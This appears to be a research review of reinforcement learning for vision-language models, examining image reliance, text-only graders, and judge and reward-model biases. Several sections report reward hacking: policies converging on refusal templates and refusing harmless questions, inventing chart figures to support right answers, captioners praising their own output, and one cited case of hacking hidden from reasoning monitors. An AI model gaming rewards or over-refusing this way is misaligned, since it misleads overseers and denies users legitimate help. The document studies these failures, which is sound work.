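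The rise in accuracy is less certain than the other half of the result. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same models, finds no significant gain in accuracy from either kind of training. On the full test sets of the same four benchmarks, Huang and colleagues' figures average 62.3% for the starting model and 60.6% for the image-trained one. On VQA-RAD, image training lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 63.5% on the full set but raised it from 54% to 63% on the sample of 100 questions. The two starting scores are so far apart that the prompts or the scoring probably differ as well as the questions.

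In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) re-tested a MedVLThinker model of this size on all six benchmarks. It averaged 53.6%, compared with 56.5% for the model it was trained from.

The fall in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance. If the two models' answers are independent, a rough 95% interval for the fall is 2 to 15 percentage points, and IS fell on all four benchmarks. Results on single benchmarks are much less certain. The text-trained model's VRS on PathVQA was −0.09, because it did better with shuffled slides (65%) than with the right ones (56%). Zafar and colleagues take this to mean that the right image disrupted patterns learned from text, but the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.05, and the intervals for the other two models on PathVQA also include zero.

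The reward alone also seems unlikely to be the cause, because the text-trained model had the same kind of reward and its sensitivity didn't fall. If grading on final answers were enough to make a model ignore images, a model that saw no images during training should show the effect at least as clearly. The effect seems to come from combining this reward with image questions that the model can often answer from their wording.

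A model may also change its answers less because it has become more decisive. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made harmless edits to images, such as shifting them by a few pixels or adding a border. Each kind of edit changed 6 to 9% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting model here, and for 36% of images, at least one of 27 edits changed the answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found a similar rate, 37.6%, in a newer and smaller model. Part of the starting model's sensitivity is therefore probably instability. Losing that instability would be an improvement, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found that stable answers are more often correct.

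Reinforcement learning could well make models rely on the image less. Jeddi and colleagues compared how often medical models are right on the first try with how often they are right at least once in 16 tries. They found that reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable on questions they already answered correctly some of the time.

The counts in *Beyond Accuracy* partly fit this explanation. Of the 34 answer changes that disappeared with image training, 17 were from one wrong answer to another, which look like noise. Another 14 were from right to wrong. Changes of this kind would disappear if the model depended less on the image, although random instability also produces some of them.

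A more direct test is to remove the image altogether. When Zafar and colleagues did this in the follow-up, the starting model's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 34.5%, while the image-trained model's fell only from 58.8% to 54.8%. With a grey square in place of the image, however, the starting model lost 13.0 points and the image-trained model 12.5, so the first result is not strong evidence that the image-trained model had stopped needing images. The starting model did worse with no image than with a grey square, perhaps because it often declined to answer or broke the format. Training that rewards giving a valid answer every time would fix that without changing how the model uses images.

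The follow-up also leaves some doubt about what shuffling meant. It gives the same accuracies for shuffled images as the first paper, but describes shuffling as cutting each image into patches and rearranging them. This is a different test from swapping in another image, because rearranging a slide's patches preserves its colours and textures, while another patient's slide may show a different disease. The first paper does include an example in which the whole image was replaced, with a chest X-ray in place of an abdominal CT scan. The image-trained model answered that it could not judge the liver from this kind of image. The text-trained model's answer mentioned the same problem but then called the liver normal.

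The follow-up's own model, CORAL, is another reason not to assume that a model with low sensitivity ignores the image. During training, CORAL earned extra reward for changing its answer when the original image was replaced with a similar-looking one that had a different correct answer. It ended with the highest accuracy (63.3%) and VRS (0.165) of the four models, but it changed its answer after shuffling only 30% of the time, less than any of the others.

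Results also vary widely by benchmark. Zafar and colleagues replaced images with their nearest lookalikes and report that this lowered scores for the starting models and both trained ones by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. So models trained on final answers still depend heavily on images for some questions. The medical figure may understate their dependence, because two similar-looking scans often show the same thing.

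### Longer reasoning

Models trained on final answers usually write out their reasoning before answering. This may also make them rely less on the image, because they draw on a growing amount of their own text.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. On five benchmarks that test whether a model describes images correctly, the reasoning models made more false claims, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. Models trained only by reinforcement learning did worse than the starting models but better than those that had first learned to imitate written reasoning. The comparison is observational, as the paper acknowledges, because these models also differ in their training data and other choices.

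They also varied the length of a single model's reasoning, for instance by shifting its internal activations in a direction that separates long answers from short ones. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose and then fell. Accuracy peaked at shorter lengths on questions about what an image shows than on mathematics problems, and leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both.

Liu and colleagues compare models across reasoning lengths by plotting perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy and taking the area under the curve, which they call RH-AUC. They first rescale both accuracies to run from 0 to 1, so RH-AUC may not reflect how well a model reads images overall. Ocean-R1-3B has a slightly higher RH-AUC than ThinkLite-VL-7B (0.53 against 0.52), although it got 52.8% of the perception questions right, compared with 63.3% for ThinkLite.

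In a later and broader comparison, *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect depends on the task. They had 14 models answer questions either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on locating things in images and by 4.8 on counting objects, but raised it by 6.1 on mathematics and 2.9 on science. These models were not trained as reasoning models, so such losses can occur without reinforcement learning. In reasoning models, they found that remarks such as "let me double-check the image" became steadily rarer as the reasoning went on. When the researchers covered a crucial part of the image, the models expressed more doubt but still seldom declined to answer.

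Attention, the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, shows a similar decline. According to *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then falls steadily. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning models give the image less attention than the models they were derived from.

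Lower attention to the image doesn't necessarily mean lower dependence on it. If a model writes "fluid at the left lung base" in its first sentence, later sentences can take that fact from the text, and the answer still depends on the film. But later sentences can also repeat a mistake from the first. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) also doubt that fading attention fully explains invented content, since attention also fades in models without long reasoning. They trace most invented content to steps where the model moves by association from one idea to another.

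These results suggest that a model writing a chest X-ray report may benefit from reasoning about what the findings mean, but may not benefit from reasoning at length about whether a faint nodule is there. This is a guess, because none of the comparisons used report writing.

### Training in games and simulated rooms

The best evidence against a general loss of dependence on the image comes from models that act in an environment. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately in each of four environments. In FrozenLake it crosses a grid without falling into holes, in EzPoints it combines two cards to make 12, in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto targets, and in Navigation it looks for objects in simulated rooms. The model receives a picture, acts, and often receives a new picture before the next action.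 Training ran for 150 steps with GRPO, which compared eight attempts at each task. Most of the reward came from success at the task, with small bonuses or penalties for format and invalid moves.

Success rates rose from 16% to 78% in FrozenLake, from 2% to 81% in EzPoints and from 13% to 80% in Sokoban. Zhang and colleagues then asked the model simple questions about still pictures from each environment, such as how many holes a map has or what number is on a blurred card. The training had never rewarded answers to these questions, but accuracy rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 points. Training the model to imitate 2,400 expert runs per environment did not produce a similar gain.

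Small classifiers trained to answer the questions from the model's internal activations helped locate the change. In FrozenLake, a classifier using the visual encoder's output stayed between 66% and 69% accurate throughout the model's training, while one using a middle layer of the language model improved from 81% to 92%. In Sokoban, the middle-layer classifier improved from 48% to 64%. The model apparently learned to make better use of visual information that its encoder already supplied.

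Jeddi and colleagues also found no consistent improvement in the visual encoder after reinforcement learning. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports stronger visual representations, but it compared training on preferences between answers with supervised training.

The evidence that attention caused the improvement is weaker. Attention per image token, relative to the average token, rose only from 0.340 to 0.358 during training. When Zhang and colleagues increased attention to the image in the untrained model, accuracy on the FrozenLake questions rose from 28.9% to 33.9%, or nine more correct answers on 180 test pictures. The gain was two answers in EzPoints and four out of 140 in Sokoban.

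These graders don't use the image either, since they check the state of the game. But the policy gets that state mainly from the image. The prompts for FrozenLake and EzPoints give the rules but not the positions of the holes or the values of the cards. With cards from 2 to 10, seven pairs can make 12, so a policy that always played the same pair would succeed about one time in seven. Reaching a success rate of 81% requires reading the cards.

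In PMC-VQA, the image-trained model answered 48% of questions correctly with a grey square and 57% with the right figure. The figure therefore added only 9 points, so learning to use it could improve the model's score much less. This is probably the most important difference between the two studies. The game-playing model was also smaller, acted over several turns and answered questions about the same kinds of pictures it had trained on. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether its answers changed with a different image, so their result shows that it read the pictures better but doesn't measure its dependence on them as Zafar and colleagues did.

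Acting over several turns doesn't seem essential. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about everyday images, charts and documents that are hard to answer from their wording. Without the images, six open models got only 1 to 9% of them right. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on these questions with GRPO raised its accuracy on all four versions of the questions and on a separate set of images. Using questions that need the image may still not be enough in long training runs, since Ye and colleagues report that prolonged training with real images can erode grounding while benchmark scores stay high.

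## What do policies do to satisfy a grader that reads only text?

Researchers were training image captioners on text-only scores well before today's vision-language models. A common reward was CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same picture. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested five captioners with and without this training. CIDEr scores rose in all five. The share of captions that named an absent object rose in three (from 8.4% to 13.6% in the worst case), stayed the same in one and fell in one. One of the three increases disappeared when the captioner chose the most likely word at each step instead of comparing several candidate captions. Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises mentions of absent objects too lightly. In their example, a caption that says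 a woman is sitting on a bench that isn't there scores 0.87, while an accurate caption without the bench scores 0.54. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) reports the same side effect of CIDEr training in later captioners.

If a reward credits captions only for avoiding absent objects, a policy can score well by naming fewer objects, as Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*. Their reward also credits captions for covering the objects in the picture, and it reduced false mentions by up to 41%. A grader that receives the image can have the same weakness. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a strong model received each picture and gave the caption a single overall score. Training on that score reduced invented details, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts.

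### Three rewards for safety questions

Yao and colleagues studied what current models do under such rewards by training Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mainly on safety questions. The policy receives a picture and a question, and should answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. Each model first learned to imitate 2,439 example replies, most of them ordinary answers to harmless questions, and then trained with GRPO on 415 harmless and 234 risky questions. A larger model had labelled the questions by risk and written a reference reply to each.

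The experiment compares three rewards, none of which uses the image when it scores a reply to a safety question:

- **R1, outcome only,** looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and checks them against the risk label. On a risky question, a refusal earns 3 points and any other reply loses 3. On a harmless question, a refusal loses 1.5 points and any other reply earns 1.5.
- **R2, answer-aware,** gives less weight to the decision to refuse and adds 3√c points, where c is the share of the reference reply's words that appear in the policy's reply.
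- **R3, evidence-aware,** adds two terms to R2. One gives credit for mentioning items from a list of what the picture shows, which has 19 entries on average. The other penalises content words that are in neither the list nor the reference reply.

All three also subtract 0.01 points per word, penalise repetition and add 0.1 points if the reply is longer than five words.

### Counting failures

To find out whether higher rewards meant better replies, Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as an evaluator. It receives the picture, the question, the risk label, the reference reply and the policy's reply, and decides whether the policy's reply is reward hacking. The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of replies that it marks as hacking. These are the rates on 320 test questions with clear risk labels:

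| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2, answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| R3, evidence by keyword | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward. Switching from R1 to R2 also reduced hacking at every size, and the 4-billion-parameter model trained on R2 had a slightly lower hacking rate than the 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1.

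A high RHR doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the failures, because the model may already have been refusing harmless questions. Yao and colleagues therefore compare each reply with the one the model gave before reinforcement learning. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR) is the hacking rate among only the questions where the new reply earns a higher reward than the old one.

Suppose the evaluator marks 40 of 100 replies as hacking, so RHR is 40%. The reward rose on 60 of the questions, and 30 of those 60 replies are hacking, so NRFR is 50%. Only 10 of the other 40 replies, or 25%, are hacking. If the failures were left over from before training, their rewards would have stayed about the same, and most of them would be among the other 40 replies. An NRFR above RHR means failures are concentrated where training raised the reward. Yao and colleagues found this pattern under both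 R1 and R2, in their smallest and largest models, and conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures.

NRFR alone isn't enough to support the conclusion, because it doesn't require the old reply to have been acceptable. If a model used to refuse a harmless question in 40 words and now refuses it in 8, its reward under R1 rises by 0.32 points. The question then counts towards NRFR, even though the model was already failing to answer it.

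The evaluator also scored the old and new replies side by side from 0 to 10. Under R1, the average score fell by 0.98 points in the smallest model and by 0.64 in the largest, so training did make replies worse. Under R2, the average rose at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, so the evidence for new failures is weaker. Yao and colleagues note that under R2, 26.4% of the largest model's replies still scored lower than before. But two replies from an unchanged model would also often get different scores, so part of that figure is probably noise.

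### Refusing whatever the image shows

Shown a photograph of kitchen knives and asked which is best for bread, a policy that has learned to refuse too often might reply, "I cannot assist. The image contains knives." Yao and colleagues included this reply in their instructions for a judging model as an example of naming objects in a picture without engaging with it.

R1 leads to too many refusals, even though it takes points away for refusing a harmless question, because it penalizes answering a risky one more. Compared with the right choice, answering a risky question scores 6 points lower, and refusing a harmless one scores 3 points lower. If the policy assigns probability p to a question being risky, refusing has the higher expected reward when 6p > 3(1 − p), that is, when p is above one third. In the training set, 36% of the questions are risky, so a policy that cannot distinguish the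 two kinds does better by refusing everything, which scores 0.12 points on average, than by answering everything, which scores −0.12.

The penalty of 0.01 points per word strengthens the incentive to refuse, because refusals are short. If an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes 8, refusing earns more reward when p exceeds 0.23.

This calculation may also explain why larger models had lower hacking rates. A model that can reliably distinguish harmless questions from risky ones earns the most by answering the harmless ones. But it doesn't explain why the largest model's replies still got worse on average under R1. That probably happened because R1 gives no credit for an answer's content. On a harmless question, six words without a refusal phrase earn 1.54 points whatever they mean, while a useful answer of 100 words earns 0.60. R2 makes longer answers worthwhile again by giving credit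 for words that match the reference reply.

Yao and colleagues also did runs in which they added ambiguous questions of low or medium risk to both the training and test sets. On these questions, R1 gives 2 points for a refusal and 0.5 for an answer. The hacking rate under R1 rose from 42.6% to 48.1% in the smallest model and from 33.2% to 39.3% in the second-smallest.

They attribute the increase to the design of the reward rather than the difficulty of the questions. Their results with R2 cast some doubt on this. R2 favours answering ambiguous questions, yet the hacking rate rose by almost as much in the smallest model, from 25.5% to 30.6%, and by 3 to 5 points at the other sizes. The ambiguous questions may simply be harder, both for the policy and for the evaluator that decides which refusals are unnecessary.

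### Inventing evidence for a right answer

A policy can also give the right answer but make up the visual evidence for it. Yao and colleagues found this on questions about charts. Suppose a bar chart shows sales by year, and the question is which year had the highest. The policy replies, "2021, because its bar reaches 84 and the next highest reaches 71." The year is right, but the bars reach 62 and 58. A grader that compares only the year with an answer key gives this reply full marks, although anyone who copies the two figures will be wrong.

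A reward for format alone gives a model even less incentive to read the chart. When Yao and colleagues used one to train the 2-billion-parameter model on chart questions, its reward rose to 4.7 times its initial level, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its initial level. With answer-aware rewards, accuracy improved about four times as much per point of reward gained as it did with the format-only reward.

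R3 was meant to discourage invented evidence on the safety questions, but it matches words, which is a poor way to check a claim. If the list for a picture contains "man", "knife" and "table", a reply that says the man is holding the knife over the table earns the same credit whether he is holding it or it is lying on the table. A reply that correctly mentions a "blade" is penalized if the list has only "knife" and the reference reply doesn't use "blade" either. The evidence credit also grows with the square root of the share of listed items that a reply mentions, so mentioning five of 19 items already earns about half of the maximum. A policy can therefore earn much of this credit by adding a few object names to an otherwise generic reply.

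The hacking rates in the table are a poor guide to how often policies invent evidence. The evaluator's instructions list unnecessary refusals, generic or irrelevant replies, templates, and replies too cautious to be useful. They don't list false descriptions of the picture, so the evaluator could pass a helpful-looking answer with invented details.

Penalising particular words can also teach a model to stop using them while continuing the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which training pressure on a model's written reasoning reduced hacking-related terms by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%.

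### Converging on a template

The clearest templates came from Yao and colleagues' stress test, which gives 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and takes away 1 point for most other replies. A reply that contains "sorry" or "cannot" without the exact phrase gets 1 point, and replies over 15 words face a penalty that grows with length. A policy can therefore learn the template in steps, first apologising, then shortening its replies, and finally using the exact phrase. The reward doesn't use the risk label, so the phrase gets 5 points whether the question is harmless or dangerous.

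Yao and colleagues used this reward to compare GRPO with RLOO and DAPO. RLOO compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO changes GRPO's clipping rule.

| Algorithm | RHR under the template reward |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48 to 53%, depending on model size |
| RLOO | 67 to 68%, depending on model size |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

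A policy that always wrote the template would still score below 100% here, because some test questions are risky and should be refused. On harmless questions, 86.1% of the replies from the 8-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO scored lower than its replies before that training.

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rates to its division by the standard deviation, which dilutes extreme rewards. If one reply in a group of eight hits the phrase and the other seven each lose a point, RLOO gives the successful reply an advantage of 6, and GRPO gives it 2.65. If the gap between the rewards were much smaller, RLOO's advantage would shrink with it, but GRPO's would still be 2.65. GRPO may therefore be the riskier choice when a grader slightly but constantly prefers some phrase.

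GRPO's lower rates may also mean only that it hadn't finished learning the template. The runs made just two passes over 500 examples, and GRPO's reward rose more slowly than that of the other two algorithms. All the runs used a KL penalty of weight 0.04. In the two-answer case that Vojnovic and Yun solved, a penalty that weak doesn't prevent a near-total collapse onto the rewarded answer. Until longer runs show whether GRPO resists the template or only takes longer to learn it, the comparison only weakly supports Yao and colleagues' advice to prefer GRPO when a reward may be faulty.

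A policy can also learn a template from a reward that wasn't designed to be exploited. In *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a judging model rated captions from 0 to 10 relative to a reference caption. Policies with 2 and 3 billion parameters eventually learned to praise their own captions instead of writing useful descriptions, and the judging model gave them high scores. A different, stronger model preferred the 3-billion-parameter policy's captions to the untrained model's only 7.8% of the time. The judging model that gave the high scores was a vision-language model, so access to images doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of failure.

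### Does checking the evidence help?

R3 had a higher hacking rate than R2 at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. For chart questions, Yao and colleagues then replaced the word list with a judging model that received the chart and decided whether it supported the reply's main claims. Replies gained a point if their claims were supported and lost one if they weren't. With this check, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable and does harm when it isn't.

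Their explanation is plausible, since the word list is easy to exploit, but the numbers don't establish either part of it. On 320 test questions, R3 adds only about 7 to 11 hacking replies at each model size. If the replies are treated as independent, the average increase is 2.6 points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.4 to 5.6, and none of the four increases is clearly different from zero by itself. The strongest single result is for the smallest model on the set with ambiguous questions, where the rate rose from 30.6% to 36.7%, but even that increase has an interval from just above zero to about 12 points.

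The drop on charts is even smaller, and the paper doesn't give the number of chart questions. If the conditions used separate samples, each would need about 2,900 questions for a 1.5-point difference to be just distinguishable from zero.

The two verifiers were also tested on different tasks. The word list checked replies to safety questions, where the usual failure is refusing too often and R2 alone left a hacking rate of 25.5%. The judging model checked replies about charts, where there is little incentive to refuse and R2 left a rate of 10.0%. The judging model might have done no better than the word list on safety questions, and a word list might have been harmless on charts, where the relevant words include exact numbers and labels.

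Another problem is that Qwen3-VL-235B served as both the judge in chart training and the evaluator. Its instructions differed between the roles, but it probably made similar mistakes in both. If it misreads a certain kind of chart, the policy can earn points for repeating the misreading, and the evaluator may then accept the result. Some or all of the fall from 10.0% to 8.5% could therefore come from the policy learning what this model accepts. The safety experiments don't have this problem because Yao and colleagues used the model there only after training.

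A clean comparison would start from one model and one set of training questions and change only the verifier. One group of runs would use R2, a second would add the word list, and a third would add the judging model, with the same number of points available for evidence in the second and third groups. Running all three on safety questions and again on charts would separate the effect of the verifier from that of the task. Each version would need several random seeds, because two runs with the same reward can easily end a point or two apart.

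The evaluator should be a model that took no part in training, preferably from another family, or people who don't know which run produced which reply. It would have to check explicitly for invented evidence. The results could be reported as in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which uses five training seeds and measures the verifier's acceptance rate separately from the rate of correct replies. If acceptance rises while correctness falls, the policy is exploiting the verifier. Measuring both rates for the word list and the judging model would show which one the policy learned to fool, and how quickly.

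Charts would be a good place to begin, because a short program can check quoted values against the chart's underlying data without a judging model. In the sales example, it could compare 84 and 71 with the true values of 62 and 58. Photographs have no such data, so people would have to check at least a sample of the replies.

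## Does a grader that is given the image use it?

A grader that receives the image can still score an answer from its wording alone. Training against such a grader would have much the same effect as training against one that can't see the image, but would take more compute. Researchers usually test a grader by giving it a question, an image and two answers, and counting how often it chooses the answer that people preferred, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

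*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three grader designs. A reward model in the narrow sense is a vision-language model whose next-word predictor has been replaced by a small network that outputs a number. It scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score is preferred. A critic writes an assessment of the answer, then converts that assessment into a number. A generative judge reads both answers together and writes which one is better. The first design is fast, which suits reinforcement learning, but it gives no reasons for its scores. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o can act as generative judges with a suitable prompt and no extra training.

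### Removing the image

The simplest test is to remove the image and ask the judge to choose again. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) defines the Image Reliance Score (IRS) as a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. The paper uses two benchmarks. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs of answers on tasks such as captioning, mathematics and reading text in pictures. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, chosen because several smaller models got them wrong.

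| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45% | 65.46% | 61.12% | 57.92% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.92% | 64.94% | 56.25% | 53.71% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28% | 62.46% | 59.46% | 55.44% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35% | 65.48% | 56.01% | 54.13% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95% | 59.96% | 48.83% | 46.31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21% | 53.32% | 44.76% | 42.63% |

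The largest IRS is 4.02 points, and two judges did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images".

That description fits the first benchmark better than the second. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 11.1 points above chance with the image and 7.9 points above chance without it, so about 29% of its margin over chance depended on the image. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the share was 41%. The IRS is small on this benchmark partly because the judges were not far above chance even with the image.

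### The more detailed answer tends to win

If judges don't get most of their accuracy from the image, they must get it from the text. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a judge compares two answers to a question asking for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly says the name isn't visible, while the other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the image doesn't show the name.

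They call this informativeness bias. An answer is more informative if it adds more to a minimal reply, such as facts, explanations or examples. To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o decide from the text alone which answer in each pair was more informative. Its choices matched human annotators' on 91% of a sample from one benchmark and 94% of a sample from the other. The bias is the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one.

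On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of pairs where they preferred the less informative one, a bias of 59 points. Gemini-2.5-Flash had a bias of 40.6 points. Overall accuracy hides this problem because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs. When Zou and colleagues sampled the pairs to raise that share to 50%, accuracy fell to about 55%.

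The 32% figure also means that a grader could score about 68% on the original benchmark by always choosing the more informative answer, without using the image or checking whether the answer is true. That is higher than any score in the table.

Length explains only part of the bias. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair without adding information, and GPT-4o's bias as a judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Some of the remaining bias could come from GPT-4o penalizing padding, since the less informative answer is usually the shorter one and so would usually be padded.

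The judges may also have been following their prompt, which listed accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria. All of these except accuracy can be judged from the text alone. The human annotators used the same criteria but evidently gave accuracy more weight.

Judges do make some use of the image, however. Removing it increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. By the definition of the bias, the image's effect on accuracy was up to 18.6 points higher on pairs where the detailed answer was the worse one than on other pairs. Suppose an image raises accuracy by 15 points on 32% of the pairs and lowers it by 3 points on the other 68%. The IRS over all pairs is then only 2.8 points, even though the image helps a lot where it is needed most.

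The example of the park suggests that some judges detect an error but fail to act on it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. They took correct answers and changed only visual facts, such as a colour or a count, keeping the reasoning plausible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to score the correct answer higher than the altered one in 30.5% of pairs. In a little over half of these failures, it had answered a direct question about the image correctly. Some of those replies were probably lucky guesses, but better perception alone would not fix all of the failures.

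If a judge with this bias provided the training reward, it would often favour a draft that adds a detail, whether or not the detail is true. For radiology reports, GREEN creates the opposite incentive, which is to leave out an uncertain nodule.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH, which needs no training. The judge first revises both answers against the image, correcting errors and removing unsupported claims. If an answer mentions a "Boeing 747" and the picture doesn't show which model the aircraft is, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that it can't confirm the model. It then merges the two revised answers into one text. Finally, it chooses between the original answers by comparing them with this text.

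The merged text has to cover the details in both answers. Zou and colleagues also tried having the judge write its own answer and use that for comparison. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1% because it started to reject correct details that its own answer didn't mention. In one case, it rejected an answer for correctly describing where a sign stood.

With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. Across eight judges and both benchmarks, gains ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points. The two oldest LLaVA models gained the least, at 2.6 to 3.3 points, probably because a judge has to read the image well to correct an answer. In one failure, the judge copied "5.2 million" from the wrong answer into the merged text, when the correct figure was 5,200 million.

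BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs with a misleadingly detailed answer from 26.3% to 45.3%, but GPT-4o still chose wrongly on more than half of them. Accuracy on the other pairs also rose, from 85.3% to 90.1%. Some of the gain may therefore not come from the image, since writing out a revision may also help a judge notice contradictions in the text. Running BIRCH without the image would show how much of the gain remains.

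BIRCH roughly doubles the time an 8-billion-parameter judge takes per pair, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds, which matters when a training run needs more than a million scores. Zou and colleagues also corrected what they considered labelling errors in both benchmarks before testing, so the benchmark scores partly measure agreement with their reading of the images, not just with the original annotators.

### Reward models learn shortcuts from their training pairs

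A prompted judge's preferences come from its general training. A reward model can also learn text shortcuts from the pairs used to train it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Devil Is in the Details*. They trained reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, on three datasets. In VLFeedback, an AI model chose the better answers. In POVID, the worse answers are correct answers with invented details added. In RLHF-V, people corrected errors in a model's answers.

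For each dataset, Li and colleagues trained one reward model with the images and one without. They then tested each model with and without images on new pairs from the same dataset.

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| With images | Without images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Without images | With images | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
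| Without images | Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A reward model that never received an image scored only 1.2 points lower on average than one that had images throughout. It was almost perfect on POVID, where the worse answers contain invented details. Those details often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could identify the worse answer by looking for irrelevant description.

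These shortcuts don't carry over well to other datasets. The models trained with images averaged 91.4% on new pairs from their own dataset but 68.1% on the other two. The POVID model scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. A VLFeedback model trained on about 3,000 instructions did almost as well on the other datasets as one trained on 79,000.

A drop between datasets could have other causes, such as different kinds of questions. Li and colleagues therefore used each text-only model to split the unfamiliar test pairs into those it got right and those it got wrong. The model trained with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. We should expect part of this gap even without shortcuts, because some pairs are hard or mislabelled and any two models will tend to get them wrong. Comparing two image-trained models with different random seeds would show how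 large that part is.

The better evidence comes from what happened when they discouraged the shortcuts. During training, they ran a text-only model alongside the main one and multiplied the main model's loss on each pair by

weight = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ),

where Lₜ is the text-only model's loss on that pair and L is the main model's. Suppose the main model gives the preferred answer a probability of 90% on two pairs. The text-only model gives it 95% on the first pair, where the wording gives the answer away, and 50% on the second, where it doesn't. The weights are then 0.33 and 0.87, so the second pair counts for more than twice as much. After training, the text-only model is no longer needed.

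Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell only from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the unfamiliar datasets.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the reward models could pick good answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model chose one. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. The answers chosen by the standard RLHF-V reward model scored only 39.9, while those chosen by the reweighted one scored 44.5. The reweighted models also did better than the standard ones in the other eight comparisons, though GPT-4o graded all of these answers and may have rewarded detail there too.

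### Labels that change with any image

A judge can also respond to an image without using what it shows. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a task in which the image is irrelevant. Thirteen judges read 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase that can be literal or figurative. "Kicked the bucket", for example, is figurative in a sentence about a grandfather's death and literal in one about spilled water. The judges had to choose one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal, using the sentence alone. Each sentence came with an image of the meaning it used, an image of the other meaning, or no image, and the main prompt told the judges to ignore any image.

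Adding a matching image changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%. For comparison, 11.6% changed when Omar and colleagues kept the image but deleted the instruction to ignore it. When the matching and misleading images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were toward the meaning the misleading image showed.

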